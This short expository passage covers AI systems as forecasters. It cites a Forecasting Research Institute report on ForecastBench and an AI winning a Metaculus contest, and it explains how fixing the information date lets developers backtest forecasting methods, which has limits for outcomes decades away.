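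AI systems may soon supply far more forecasts to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports on a test of such systems with a changing set of questions, and in September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal contest for the first time. Developers can give a system only the information available on some past date, change its instructions and have it forecast the same event again, whereas a person would remember the first attempt. This could show which methods work over a year or two much sooner than waiting for new outcomes would, but it cannot test a forecast about 2040, because the outcome is not yet known.
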